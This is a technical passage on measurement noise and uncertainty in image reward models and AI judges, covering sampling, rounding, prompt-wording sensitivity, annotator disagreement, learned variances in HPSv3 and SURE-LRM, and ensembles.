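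Repeat noise matters most when the differences between systems are small. On one group of at least 420 tasks, Oshima and colleagues report an average of 4.453 out of 10 for the generator Nano Banana and 4.433 when an added program rewrites its prompts. If a judge's total score for a single picture varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, then with two judges and 420 tasks, noise alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.024 between two equally good systems, which is larger than the reported gap of 0.020.

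### What a temperature of zero changes

Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling, and with it most of the variation between runs. It doesn't make the mark more accurate.

The earlier picture has a 41% probability of a 7 and a 39% probability of an 8. If a second picture has these two probabilities swapped, their average marks are almost equal, at 7.19 and 7.21. At temperature zero, however, the judge always gives the first picture 7 and the second 8, a full point apart. Averaging the marks by their probabilities, as Jin and colleagues do for Z-Reward, keeps the difference at 0.02.

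Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off hurts a judge's agreement with people, but their SummaC results only weakly support this. Accuracy without sampling is 0.2 to 0.7 points below that of the average sampled run, which is no more than the typical variation between runs. The benefit of using several runs is clearer, as a majority vote over three sampled runs beats the single run without sampling by 1.4 to 3.0 points. Sampled answers can differ, so a vote can correct some of the errors in a single answer.

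### Rounding differences

Even at temperature zero, a judge may give different answers to identical requests, because computers store numbers with limited precision. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. For example, bfloat16, a number format common in neural networks, can store only even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice leaves the total unchanged. Adding the two 1s first, then 256, gives 258. Hardware usually keeps more digits while it adds, which makes the errors much smaller, but the order can still matter.

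Graphics processors add long lists of numbers by splitting them into parts and summing the parts at the same time. How they split a sum depends on the chip, the software, and often the batch size, which is the number of inputs processed together. A company that offers a judge over the internet batches requests as they arrive, so the same request may share a processor with two others in the morning and forty in the evening, and the additions may happen in a different order.

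Models that output a score directly, such as PickScore and HPSv3, give identical scores only when the hardware, software and batching stay the same. Changing these should normally affect only the last few decimal places. A difference in the sixth decimal place could reverse a comparison only if the two images were nearly tied.

A judge that writes text can turn the same tiny difference into a large one. If 7 has a probability of 40.001% and 8 has 39.999%, a small rounding error can make 8 more likely than 7 and change the score by a whole point. If the judge reasons before scoring, there are many more places where a near tie can change a word. All the later words depend on the changed one, so the reasoning can end at a different score.

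Fixing the random seed makes the software draw the same random numbers each time, so the sampled text repeats as long as the probabilities do. But rounding can change the probabilities slightly, and a draw close to the boundary between two words can then select the other word. For a latent reward model, fixing the seed means adding the same noise on every run. The score no longer varies, but it still depends on which seed the operator chose.

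### Changes in wording

Rewording the scoring prompt can change a model's score even after every random step has been removed. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven general models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families at temperature zero. They used four versions of every scoring prompt: the original, one with misspelled words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with five verbs or adjectives replaced by synonyms. In one prompt for scoring text, "task" became "tsak" and "evaluate" became "assess".

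The image experiments used the prompts of VIEScore, a method for scoring generated and edited pictures. To measure perceptual quality, the judge gives one mark from 0 to 10 for how natural the picture looks and another for how free it is from distortions, watermarks and similar flaws. The pictures came from three tasks: generating an image from a guide such as an edge map, editing an image according to an instruction, and editing only a marked area.

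The analysis borrows a model from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Here the pictures take the place of the students and the wordings take the place of the questions. The probability that picture j gets a rating of at least k under wording p is

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p (θ_j − β_pk)))

θ_j is the quality of picture j as this judge perceives it, and it is the same for all four wordings. β_pk is the quality at which a rating of k or higher becomes more likely than not under wording p, and α_p describes how sharply that wording separates better pictures from worse ones. Suppose that θ is 1 and the threshold for a rating of 8 is 0.5. With α = 2 the picture has a 73% chance of getting at least an 8, and with α = 6 the chance is 95%.

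Choi and colleagues derive two measures of consistency from the fitted model. The first, C_V, starts from the pictures that received the same rating under one wording. If the rating is precise, these pictures should have similar values of θ. Choi and colleagues compute the variance of θ within each rating and combine the results into one number per wording. C_V is the standard deviation of the four numbers divided by their mean, and they accept values below 0.1. The second measure, written ρ, is a reliability:

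ρ = Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + mean σ_j²)

Var(θ̂) is the variance of the estimated quality across pictures, and σ_j² is the uncertainty of the estimate for picture j. Values above 0.7 count as acceptable.

On VIEScore, every combination of judge and task fails on C_V, which ranges from 0.16 to 1.32, but passes on ρ, which ranges from 0.80 to 0.96. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the perceptual quality of edited pictures, its C_V is 1.14 both with and without a marked area, while its ρ is 0.92 with one and 0.93 without. For judges of text, C_V was mostly below 0.3. Choi and colleagues take these results to mean that judges of images are more sensitive to wording than judges of text, but order pictures reliably once the wording is fixed.

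C_V compares how precise the ratings are under different wordings, not the scores themselves, so a C_V of 1.14 doesn't mean that the scores changed completely. A judge might use all eleven marks under three of the wordings but give nearly everything a 5 or an 8 under the fourth. Each mark would then cover a much wider range of quality. If three wordings had the same spread of θ within a rating, the fourth would need a spread six to nine times as large to produce a C_V of 1.14, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. The order of the images could still be almost the same under all four wordings.

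Another result in the study suggests that something like this happened. McDonald's ω, an older measure of how closely several sets of scores agree, is 0.91 and 0.92 for the same two Gemini cases. Changing a few words in the prompt seems to affect how the judge uses the scale more than how it ranks the pictures. This would be a serious problem for anyone comparing average scores from different versions of a prompt, but it matters less if every picture is scored with the same prompt.

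The contrast between images and text could also come from the rating scales rather than from vision. VIEScore uses an eleven-point scale, while the text tasks use scales with two to five points. More points leave fewer pictures at each rating, which makes the variance within a rating harder to estimate. VIEScore's bootstrap standard errors are below 0.01, which suggests that chance isn't the main cause, but they can't separate the effect of the scale from the effect of using pictures. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that VIEScore is the only image method in the study.

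The design doesn't include repeated runs of the unchanged prompt. Choi and colleagues describe the outputs at temperature zero as deterministic, but they sent their requests through OpenRouter, which forwards them to models on other companies' servers. Rounding differences could therefore have changed some ratings between wordings. The effect is probably small, and they could have measured it by running the original prompt a second time.

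More detailed instructions don't reliably help. They generally made text judges more consistent on one set of dialogues. Choi and colleagues then gave the image judges fuller instructions and asked them to reason before scoring. For the perceptual quality of images edited in a marked area, Gemini's C_V fell from 1.14 to 0.22, but its ρ also fell, from 0.92 to 0.59. For edits without a marked area, its C_V rose to 1.52.

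A high ρ also doesn't show that a judge is accurate. The model estimates θ_j from four ratings that the same judge gives the same picture under nearly identical prompts. When those ratings agree, the estimate looks precise even if the judge is wrong. The seven judges gave each picture similar perceptual-quality ratings under every wording, but those ratings had little correlation with human ratings (−0.13 to 0.22 across the judges).

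All of these changes were small. Choi and colleagues treat a fully rewritten question, or a rubric in a different order, as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. This makes sense for an experiment, but people who use judges rewrite their prompts all the time and often keep comparing the scores. The variation they see could well be larger than in the study.

### Changes to the image file

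Scorers based on CLIP can give a different score after a harmless change to the image file, even though they aren't given a written scoring question. The effect depends a lot on how the software prepares the picture for the network. CLIP's standard preparation shrinks a picture until its shorter side is 224 pixels and then keeps only the central square. Trimming one row of pixels from a 1,024-pixel picture changes the shrinking slightly, so almost every pixel value that reaches the network changes a little. The score usually changes too, and because the model has no random step, one run before the edit and one after are enough to measure the effect.

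The same preparation can also hide changes that should matter. A picture 1,536 pixels wide and 1,024 high loses a third of its width when the software keeps the central square. If someone had already cropped the left and right edges, removing a person at each side, the network would receive nearly the same input and the score would hardly change. Testing only harmless edits would miss this, since a scorer could pass because it discards detail. It helps to also include some edits that clearly damage the picture and check that they lower the score.

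The compression that produces a latent may lose fine detail, and Liu and colleagues warn that reward models working on latents may give too little weight to pixel-level flaws. A latent model's score might therefore change very little when someone compresses a JPEG more strongly, even when the damage is plainly visible. An image's size can also affect its score. When training DiNa-LRM, Liu and colleagues resized each picture to the nearest of a fixed set of resolutions, and more than 80% of the pictures kept their original size. A picture of an unusual shape has to be stretched, shrunk or cropped more than most, so its score may depend more on how the software does this.

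Presentation order affects only some scorers. PickScore, HPSv3 and DiNa-LRM score each picture separately, so the order of two pictures doesn't matter. A vision-language judge that receives both pictures in one request might favor the first, and repeating the request in the same order can't reveal that bias.

Swapping the order of two pictures can show how much the order affects a judge's preference. Suppose a judge picks A in 75% of runs when A comes first and in 45% when A comes second. The average of 60% is a better estimate of its preference, and the 30-point gap measures the effect of the order. With only one order, the judge would have seemed to favor A either strongly or not at all. Choi and colleagues analyze only ratings of single items, and they list position preferences among the problems their analysis doesn't capture.

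For any of these edits, the change in the margin between two pictures' scores is more informative than the change in a single score. If saving both pictures as JPEGs lowers each score by 0.2, their ranking stays the same. If it lowers only one score by 0.2, it can reverse any pair with a margin below 0.2. The most useful test applies the same edit to both pictures in many pairs and counts how often the winner changes. That rate can be compared with the flip rate for unedited files, which is zero for PickScore and 0.023 for DiNa-LRM at its default noise level.

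## Disagreement among the people who supplied the labels

Disagreement between people affects a score through the training labels, whereas added noise, sampled text and reworded prompts affect it after training. Two people can choose differently between the same two pictures, and one person's choice can change from one day to another. Both are aleatoric uncertainty for an ordinary reward model.

Disagreement in the labels can't by itself make a fixed model's score for a picture vary. It mainly shrinks the margins between pictures.

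### How often two people agree

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two people choose the same picture from a pair, which would be 50% if they chose at random. Xu and colleagues measured this for ImageReward on 778 pairs from 40 prompts. For HPDv2, the dataset used to train and test HPSv2, Wu and colleagues had ten people rank each test group of nine or ten pictures, then compared the rankings pair by pair. The other published figures measure something other than this pairwise agreement.

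| Dataset | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Two annotators choose the same picture | 65.3% |
| HPDv2 | Two annotators choose the same picture | 78.1% |
| HPDv2 | One annotator's choice matches the averaged ranking | 85.0% |
| HPDv2 | "Convergence", as reported by Ma and colleagues | 59.9% |
| HPDv3 | "Convergence", as reported by Ma and colleagues | 76.5% |
| Pick-a-Pic | A person correctly predicts a user's choice | 68.0% |

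The 13-point gap between ImageReward and HPDv2 may be due more to which images were compared than to the annotators. The HPDv2 test set mixes strong and weak generators, and agreement depends heavily on which two made the images. It is 93.1% for images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker model, and 61.6% for images from two weak models, FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 it is 65.2%, almost exactly the ImageReward figure, and Wu and colleagues note that ImageReward's test images all come from Stable Diffusion. A dataset can therefore reach a higher figure by including more pairs from generators of unequal quality.

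The HPDv3 figure is harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each pair and describe convergence as the agreement among them, but give no formula. Their measure can't be the one that gave 78.1% for HPDv2, because they report 59.9% for that dataset. The table therefore doesn't show whether two people agree more often on HPDv3 than on HPDv2.

Agreement is difficult to measure directly for Pick-a-Pic because users judge pictures for prompts they wrote themselves, so Kirstain and colleagues report how well other people predict a user's choice. Their model, PickScore, is right 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for people, and they call this superhuman. A model can exceed human accuracy just by predicting the majority preference. If 70% of people prefer picture A, two random people agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always picks A matches a random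 person's choice 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues give the same explanation for HPSv2, whose accuracy of 83.3% on HPDv2 is higher than the 78.1% agreement between two people but lower than the 85.0% agreement between one person and the average.

Disagreement between people also limits how accurate any model can be. If people split in the same proportion on every ImageReward pair, 65.3% agreement would mean a split of about 78 to 22. If instead they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would be unanimous on about 31%. A model that always picked the more popular picture would predict one person's choice 78% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second. HPSv3's 66.8% on ImageReward's test set is therefore closer to the best possible result than it looks. The limit may be somewhat higher for that test set, since Xu and colleagues took its prompts from annotators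 who agreed more with the researchers.

Xu and colleagues' table also lists a single annotator's agreement with the annotators' majority choice as only 53.9%. This is hard to explain, because agreement with a majority should normally be higher than agreement with one random member of the group, which was 65.3%. Different ways of counting might account for it, but the 53.9% is a poor basis for any conclusion.

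All of these annotators were selected or instructed in some way. Wu and colleagues hired 61% of the candidates who took their ranking test and gave them written principles for weighing beauty against fit to the prompt. Ma and colleagues required annotators to match a reference set judged by professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Screening removes careless answers, but it can also remove people with unusual taste, so viewers in general probably disagree more than these annotators did.

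Ratings show a similar amount of disagreement. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), three people rated each picture on a five-point scale. All three gave the same mark for about 25% of samples, and their marks lay within one point of each other for about 85%. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance. If 5% of all marks were 1, 20% were 2, 35% were 3, 28% were 4 and 12% were 5, three marks drawn at random from different pictures would lie within one point of each other 42% of the time. *KnowVis* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, of 0.717 among three annotators. This is below the usual standard of 0.8, even though the annotators had completed training, a pilot round and a qualification test.

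### How often one person repeats a judgment

Two people may disagree because their tastes differ or because neither is very consistent. Suppose everyone had the same taste but chose against it one time in five, through inattention or indecision. Two people would then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), not far from the ImageReward figure, and one person asked twice would give the same answer equally often. Only repeated judgments by the same person can distinguish inconsistency from a difference in taste.

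There is little evidence of this kind. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports that one annotator rated a subset of images again after six months, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.54 between the two rounds. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and counts a two-point difference four times as heavily as a one-point difference. The study attributes the changes to the annotator's growing sensitivity to errors in how the images depict people and cultures, not to ambiguous images.

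If that is right, much of the change is drift rather than random noise. Comparing images in pairs would cancel some kinds of drift, because an annotator who becomes one point stricter about everything still prefers the same picture in each pair. But an annotator who becomes stricter about only one kind of error will start to reverse earlier choices.

A test with text suggests that people are least consistent when the choice is close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They were much less likely to choose the same answer again if they had first called it only slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their models only on pairs where people had called one answer much better.

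A model can at least partly predict differences in taste if its data identifies who made each choice. Pick-a-Pic includes user identifiers, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses them to fit personalized rewards for the 631 users who made the most choices. Such a model still couldn't predict choices that the same person would make differently from one week to the next.

### What disagreement does to a score

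When a network gives a large group of similar pairs the same margin m, it gets the lowest average loss by predicting the share p of people who choose picture A. The reason is that the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss is the predicted probability minus p. The best margin is therefore

m = log(p / (1 − p))

The best margin shrinks towards zero as people disagree more. It is 4.6 if 99% of people choose A, 2.2 if 90% do, 0.85 if 70% do, and 0 if they split evenly.

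Disagreement among labelers doesn't make a trained model's score for the same image vary, because the weights stay fixed after training and the model doesn't receive the labels when it scores a picture. If PickScore trained on a million pairs on which labelers were evenly split, it would learn to give both pictures in each pair almost the same score, and it would repeat those scores exactly on every run.

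A ranking is easier to reverse when the two scores are close, as in the pairs that DiNa-LRM's added noise reorders. But the noise is what makes those scores vary, and disagreement among labelers explains only why they were close.

Disagreement can affect the score itself when training data are limited. If the network has only n labels for the group, the share it learns from will differ from the true share by chance. The standard error of the resulting margin is about

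1 / √(n p (1 − p))

With 100 labels and a true share of 55%, the best margin is 0.20 and its standard error is also 0.20. About one in six models trained on fresh sets of 100 labels would put the two pictures in the wrong order. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.02 and a reversal is practically impossible.

Contested pairs change order more easily because their margins are small, even though their standard errors aren't the largest in this calculation. At a share of 90%, the standard error with 100 labels is 0.33, because a small change in a lopsided share means a large change in the margin. But the margin is 2.2, so the order is safe.

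This variation appears between models trained on different labels, not between two runs of one model. It comes from human disagreement, but it counts as epistemic uncertainty because more labels would reduce it. Retraining on the same labels with a new random seed would miss much of it, because every model would learn from whichever majority happened to arise in those labels.

Disagreement among labelers can also reach the output through a predicted variance. A variance head estimates how uncertain a score is, and a deterministic model gives the same estimate on every run. The score varies only if someone samples from the predicted distribution. Similarly, a vision-language judge trained on labels from people who gave similar pictures a 6 or an 8 may split its probability between those scores, and sampling then makes its score for the same image vary between runs.

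### Learning a variance from comparisons

Nobody labels pictures with a variance, so the model has to estimate it from the pattern of choices. Thurstone's formula shows how this is possible. Suppose a weak picture scores −2, a strong one scores 2, and two others score 0. One of the two middling pictures is unremarkable and the other is divisive. The divisive picture has a variance of 8.5, and the other three each have a variance of 0.5.

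The unremarkable picture beats the weak one 98% of the time and loses to the strong one just as often. For the divisive picture, both figures are 75%. A larger variance explains both differences. A different score can't, because raising or lowering it would shift both win rates in the same direction.

A single pair of pictures isn't enough to estimate both the margin between their scores and the variance. If 75% of people prefer A, a margin of 0.67 with a total variance of 1 fits as well as a margin of 2 with a total variance of 9. Estimating the two separately requires many comparisons that share the same or similar pictures, and a constraint that fixes the scale.

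HPSv3 learns its spread from comparisons in this way. Its two outputs are the mean μ and spread σ of a bell curve, and the training formula of Ma and colleagues treats each picture's score as a draw from that curve. The predicted preference is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over all possible draws for both pictures. A standard approximation gives

P ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πS/8)))

where m is the difference between the two means and S is the sum of the two variances. With a margin of 2 and no spread, the prediction is 88%. If both pictures have a standard deviation of 2, so that S is 8, it falls to 73%.

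This differs slightly from Thurstone's formula, in which a variance of zero makes the better picture certain to win. HPSv3 keeps the ordinary Bradley-Terry randomness in the choice and adds the spread to it. The spread limits how much an inconsistent label changes the scores, because a pair with a large S incurs a smaller loss when a label contradicts the predicted order. Researchers disagree about whether such a spread belongs to the reward or only to people's choices.

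With the same 7-billion-parameter network, this loss gives slightly higher accuracy than the ordinary one on all four test sets:

| Training loss | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking loss | 66.1% | 70.6% | 85.3% | 76.3% |
| Loss with predicted spread | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

The gain is largest on Pick-a-Pic, where the labels are individual users' choices. This is consistent with the loss helping when labels are inconsistent, but the other gains are small enough that retraining might change them. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether σ is larger for pictures people disagree about. Comparing σ with the disagreement among HPDv3's 9 to 19 annotators would test that directly.

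The choice of training data may limit what σ can learn. Ma and colleagues took about 650,000 of their 1.5 million training pairs from HPDv3, using only pairs with a confidence score of at least 0.95. In one of their examples, eight of nine annotators agreed and the confidence was 0.98. They used a filtering model to select another 250,000 pairs from HPDv2. Contested pairs must therefore come mainly from the remaining 620,000, which are random subsets of Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward, plus users' choices from Midjourney.

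Removing pairs that people disagreed about also affects the scores. If nearly everyone agrees on the remaining pairs, the model learns large margins for them and has little evidence about how small the margin should be when people disagree. The labels are cleaner, but people will disagree just as much about the images the model scores later.

### SURE-LRM's predicted variance

*Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* describes SURE-LRM, a latent reward model from August 2026 that builds on DiNa-LRM. SURE-LRM keeps DiNa-LRM's noise-dependent variance as a minimum and adds a residual variance, which the network predicts from the noisy picture, the prompt and the noise level.

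For each training pair, m is the score of the picture that the person preferred minus the score of the other one. S is the sum of the two pictures' variances. By Thurstone's formula, the predicted probability of the person's choice is

P = Φ(m / √S)

and the loss is −log P. A positive m means that the model ranked the pair correctly, and a negative m means that it didn't.

Suppose that m is −1. With S equal to 1, the model gave the person's choice a probability of only 16%, and the loss is 1.84. Raising S to 4 brings the probability up to 31% and the loss down to 1.18. For a wrong ranking, then, a larger variance always lowers the loss, because it moves the prediction towards 50%. For a correct ranking with m equal to 1, the same change raises the loss from 0.17 to 0.37. The slope of the loss shows this for every case:

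dL/dS = [φ(q) / Φ(q)] × m / (2 S^(3/2)), with q = m / √S

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Everything except m is positive, so training lowers the variance after a correct ranking and raises it after a wrong one. If m is zero, this loss has no effect on the variance.

Over many similar pairs, these pushes balance when the predicted probability equals the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. If the margin stayed at 1, S would settle at about 1.4 if the model ranked 80% of the pairs correctly and at about 16 if it ranked 60% correctly.

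The variance therefore reflects how often the model's ranking is wrong, whatever the reason. For example, the loss raises the variance if people disagree about neon portraits, so that no ranking could be right much more than half the time, and also if people agree about cutaway drawings but the network can't yet tell the drawings apart. SURE-LRM's variance can thus include epistemic as well as aleatoric uncertainty, even though Thurstone's formula describes it as variation in perceived quality.

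The formula also depends only on the sum of the two variances. If S is 4, the prediction is the same whether the variances are 1 and 3, 3 and 1, or 2 and 2. The loss therefore pushes both variances equally hard, even if only one of the pictures is divisive. As the paper acknowledges, differences between individual pictures can emerge only because the same variance head handles many comparisons. If neon portraits keep producing unexpected results against many different pictures, the head can learn to associate neon with high variance. HPSv3 has the same limitation because its formula also uses only the sum.

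### Keeping the variance under control

A network that predicts its own variance can limit its loss without learning to rank. Early in training its rankings are close to random, and a very large S holds the loss at about 0.69 by giving every pair a probability of about 50%. For pairs with margins near zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is inversely proportional to √S. Raising S from 1 to 100 makes this gradient ten times smaller, so the network may stop learning to rank.

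Something like this probably happened when SURE-LRM was trained with the preference loss alone. It averaged 52.00% accuracy over four test sets, barely above guessing. DiNa-LRM uses the same type of formula with a variance that the network can't change, and it reaches 71.49% with the same generator network. So the formula evidently works, and SURE-LRM most likely failed because its network could raise the variance.

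SURE-LRM adds three terms to the loss. The first penalizes the logarithm of each variance, which discourages large variances. The second penalizes any pair whose margin is below a set minimum, however large the variance is. The third keeps the scores near zero, since comparisons don't fix the scores' zero point.

| Training loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Preference loss alone | 52.00% |
| All terms except the variance penalty | 68.72% |
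| All terms except the minimum margin | 71.41% |
| All terms except the anchor at zero | 71.58% |
| All terms | 73.54% |

The extra terms make the predicted probability harder to interpret. Training no longer just matches it to the share of people who prefer a picture, because the variance penalty lowers S and the minimum margin raises m, and both changes make the model more confident. The variances could still rank pictures correctly from certain to uncertain, but their size depends partly on how strongly the developers weighted each term.

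The full SURE-LRM model is 2.05 points more accurate than DiNa-LRM on average, and more than half of that gain comes from one test set, GenAI-Bench. With another generator network, Z-Image-Turbo, the average gain is only 0.53 points. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the variance head, because SURE-LRM's loss differs in other ways.

### Does the predicted variance find mistakes?

*Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* tests the predicted variance more directly on 2,000 pairs. SURE-LRM ranks 79.40% of all the pairs correctly, 90.10% of the half with the lowest predicted variance, and about 68.7% of the other half.

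The residual variance averages 0.214 for wrongly ranked pairs and 0.172 for correctly ranked ones, a difference of 24%, but the two groups overlap considerably. The AUROC is 0.694, which means that a randomly chosen wrongly ranked pair has a higher variance than a randomly chosen correctly ranked pair 69.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A user could gain a lot of accuracy by discarding the half of the pairs with the highest variance, but couldn't rely on the variance to identify a particular mistake.

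The variance is also related to people's confidence. In a condition that the paper labels u = 0 and defines in its supplement, the rank correlation with human confidence is 0.796. The average residual variance is 0.237 where people were least confident and 0.067 where they were most confident. This is good evidence that the variance is related to how difficult people find a choice, especially since the model was never trained on confidence ratings.

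However, all of these pairs appeared in the training data, and the paper says that the results don't test calibration on held-out pairs. This matters most when the variance is used to find mistakes. During training, the loss raised the variance of a pair whenever the model ranked it wrongly, so finding higher variances on those same mistakes afterwards is partly a check that training worked. On new pictures, the head would have to identify difficult pairs without having been trained on the person's choices.

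A held-out test should also compare the variance with a simpler signal, the margin between the two images' scores. Reward models tend to be right more often when the margin is large, so discarding pairs with small margins is already a way to remove doubtful ones. A variance head is useful for this purpose only if it helps identify mistakes that the margin misses. SURE-REFL, a companion method for training generators, already uses the variance to weight each reward.

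### Z-Reward's distribution over marks

Jin and colleagues train Z-Reward on marks, which avoids the problem of separating two variances. It predicts the probability of each mark separately for fit to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. One picture might get a 20% probability of 3.5, 60% of 4 and 20% of 4.5, while another might get 50% each for 3 and 5. Both average 4, but the second distribution is much wider.

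Jin and colleagues usually have only one mark per training picture, and they describe the second distribution as the model's uncertainty over plausible neighbouring marks, not as an observed distribution of annotators' marks. They don't claim that it predicts half of all raters will give a 3.

The model can still learn something about disagreement from one mark per picture. Part of the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the annotator's mark. If a hundred pictures look alike to the network, and 20 are marked 3.5, 60 are marked 4 and 20 are marked 4.5, this part of the loss is lowest when the model gives those marks probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. As with SURE-LRM, the spread doesn't show whether the raters disagreed or the pictures differed in ways the network missed.

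Annotators mark pictures against the rubric, then compare pictures made for the same prompt and move some marks by half a point. Quality checkers review the results, and Jin and colleagues keep only data from annotators whose audited accuracy is high enough. These steps probably make the marks more uniform than ordinary viewers' marks would be. The other parts of the training loss reward the model for correctly predicting the average mark and the gap between two averages, so they don't directly teach it the correct spread of marks.

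The smaller version of Z-Reward may also learn some of the larger version's randomness. If half of the larger model's reasoning attempts end in a confident 4 and half in a confident 4.5, a smaller model trained to match all of them does best by giving each score a 50% probability. Its predicted spread then includes variation from the larger model rather than from people.

The spread disappears when the model averages the marks into a score, and the main results test only that average. The larger model correctly orders 89.6% of pairs with different human scores, and 98.9% of pairs whose scores differ by more than half a point, so nearly all its mistakes are on pairs that people rated as close. Testing whether the spread predicts disagreement would require comparing it with several people's marks for the same picture. Jin and colleagues' test set has several marks per picture, but they drop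 the highest and lowest before combining the rest, which removes much of the disagreement that such a test would need.

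## What the model has not learned

Even if everyone agreed about every training pair, the pairs wouldn't determine what score each new picture should get. HPSv3 has thousands of parameters for every training comparison, so many settings of them would fit the comparisons about equally well. Random factors, such as the starting weights of the scoring output and the order of the pairs, determine which setting training finds.

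Suppose people chose the sunset in every training pair that included one, and all the sunsets were orange. One scoring function might reward sunsets and another might reward orange light, and both would fit the data perfectly. They would give quite different scores to a kitchen under an orange lamp. A few hundred comparisons of orange kitchens would probably rule one out, so the uncertainty about the kitchen's score is epistemic.

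Replicas can reveal this uncertainty by scoring the kitchen differently. But their scores can also differ for a reason unrelated to the picture, and this effect can be much larger.

### The free constant

Add a constant c(q) to every score for prompt q, and Bradley-Terry gives

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(r_A + c(q)) − (r_B + c(q))])) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The constant cancels, as it does in Thurstone's formula, so no number of comparisons between pictures for the same prompt can determine it.

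Training doesn't pull the constant towards any particular value either. For each pair, the slope of the loss is −(1 − P) with respect to the preferred picture's score and +(1 − P) with respect to the other picture's score, where P is the predicted probability of the person's choice. If the output layer adds the same constant to every score, the two slopes cancel and the constant stays at its random starting value, unless another term in the loss moves it.

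In the following invented example, two replicas score three pictures for one prompt. Centring subtracts each replica's mean, 0.8 for A and 2.3 for B, from its scores.

| Picture | Replica A | Replica B | Raw gap (B − A) | A, centred | B, centred | Centred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

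The two replicas' raw scores for the same picture differ by about 1.5, which is more than the difference between any two pictures within either replica. After centring, the two scores differ by at most 0.1. Both replicas rank the pictures in the same order. One predicts that people will prefer picture 2 to picture 1 67% of the time, and the other predicts 62%. Using the standard deviation of the raw scores as the uncertainty would give 1.13 for picture 1, whereas the centred scores give 0.07.

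Centring has to treat each prompt separately, because the constant can change from prompt to prompt. It can also make a disagreement about one picture look like a disagreement about others. If replica B had given picture 3 a score of 5.8, its mean would rise to 3.3 and the centred gaps would be −0.9, −1.1 and 2.0, so the replicas would seem to disagree about all three pictures. Margins avoid this problem. The margin between pictures 1 and 2 would still be 0.7 in one replica and 0.5 in the other. If a prompt has only one picture, there is nothing to compare it with, and the spread of its raw scores has no clear meaning.

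Comparisons constrain the scale of the scores, because doubling every difference between two images' scores would change a predicted preference of 73% to 88%. For a model trained on ratings, such as Z-Reward, the ratings also fix the zero point, so no part of the difference between its replicas' raw scores comes from an arbitrary offset.

*RewardUQ* warns that developers often overlook the constant and that it can make an ensemble's standard deviations far too large. To correct this, it adds γ(r_A + r_B)² to the training loss, which pulls the average of each pair's scores towards zero without favouring either item. SURE-LRM's anchor at zero has a similar effect. The penalty may not always be necessary, since the best settings the researchers found for an ensemble of small scoring networks had γ = 0 for three of the ten base models.

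### Ten heads on one network

In a 2025 experiment with text, reported in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, ten reward models with the same training data and settings gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. The free constant makes these differences harder to interpret.

According to the paper's appendix, the ten models share one network and differ only in their scoring outputs, or heads. The researchers fine-tuned a language model of about 2 billion parameters, with one head, on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then froze the network, added nine more heads, and trained all ten heads. Each head is a single layer of 2,048 weights.

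The researchers scored people's preferred responses from four test sets. The variance across the ten heads ranged from 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4 in each set, so a typical standard deviation was about 2. The paper does not describe centring the scores, which means these variances include the free constant.

The researchers computed the variance of the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, which would be zero if the heads differed only by a constant. It was substantial, so the heads disagree about more than the zero point. But this doesn't show how much of the original variance comes from the zero point. If each score has variance V across the heads and the two scores have covariance C, the margin has variance 2V − 2C. With V = 4 and a margin variance of 2, for example, C would be 3, so three quarters of the raw variance would be common to both responses and irrelevant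 to which is better.

Some of the spread may also be left over from the heads' random starting weights. This type of optimizer moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. The rate started at 0.00001 and fell over 2,060 steps, so a weight could move by only about 0.01 in total. A common random start for a layer of this size gives weights of up to about 0.022. Longer training might therefore have brought the heads closer together. But retraining the whole network ten times could produce disagreements that heads on a shared network can't have.

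### Ensembles

To estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, a researcher trains K replicas, scores both pictures of a pair with each one, and computes the K margins. If m_k is the margin from replica k and m̄ is the mean of all K margins, the uncertainty is their standard deviation:

u = √( Σ (m_k − m̄)² / (K − 1) )

The replicas can be trained on the same data with different random seeds, or each can also get its own resampled dataset. The usual resampling method, the bootstrap, randomly draws as many pairs as the original dataset contains, allowing repeats, so each new dataset leaves out about 37% of the original pairs. Resampling captures the effect of chance in the labels, which new seeds alone would miss. For data like ImageReward's, resampling whole prompts would be better, because comparisons taken from one ranking aren't independent.

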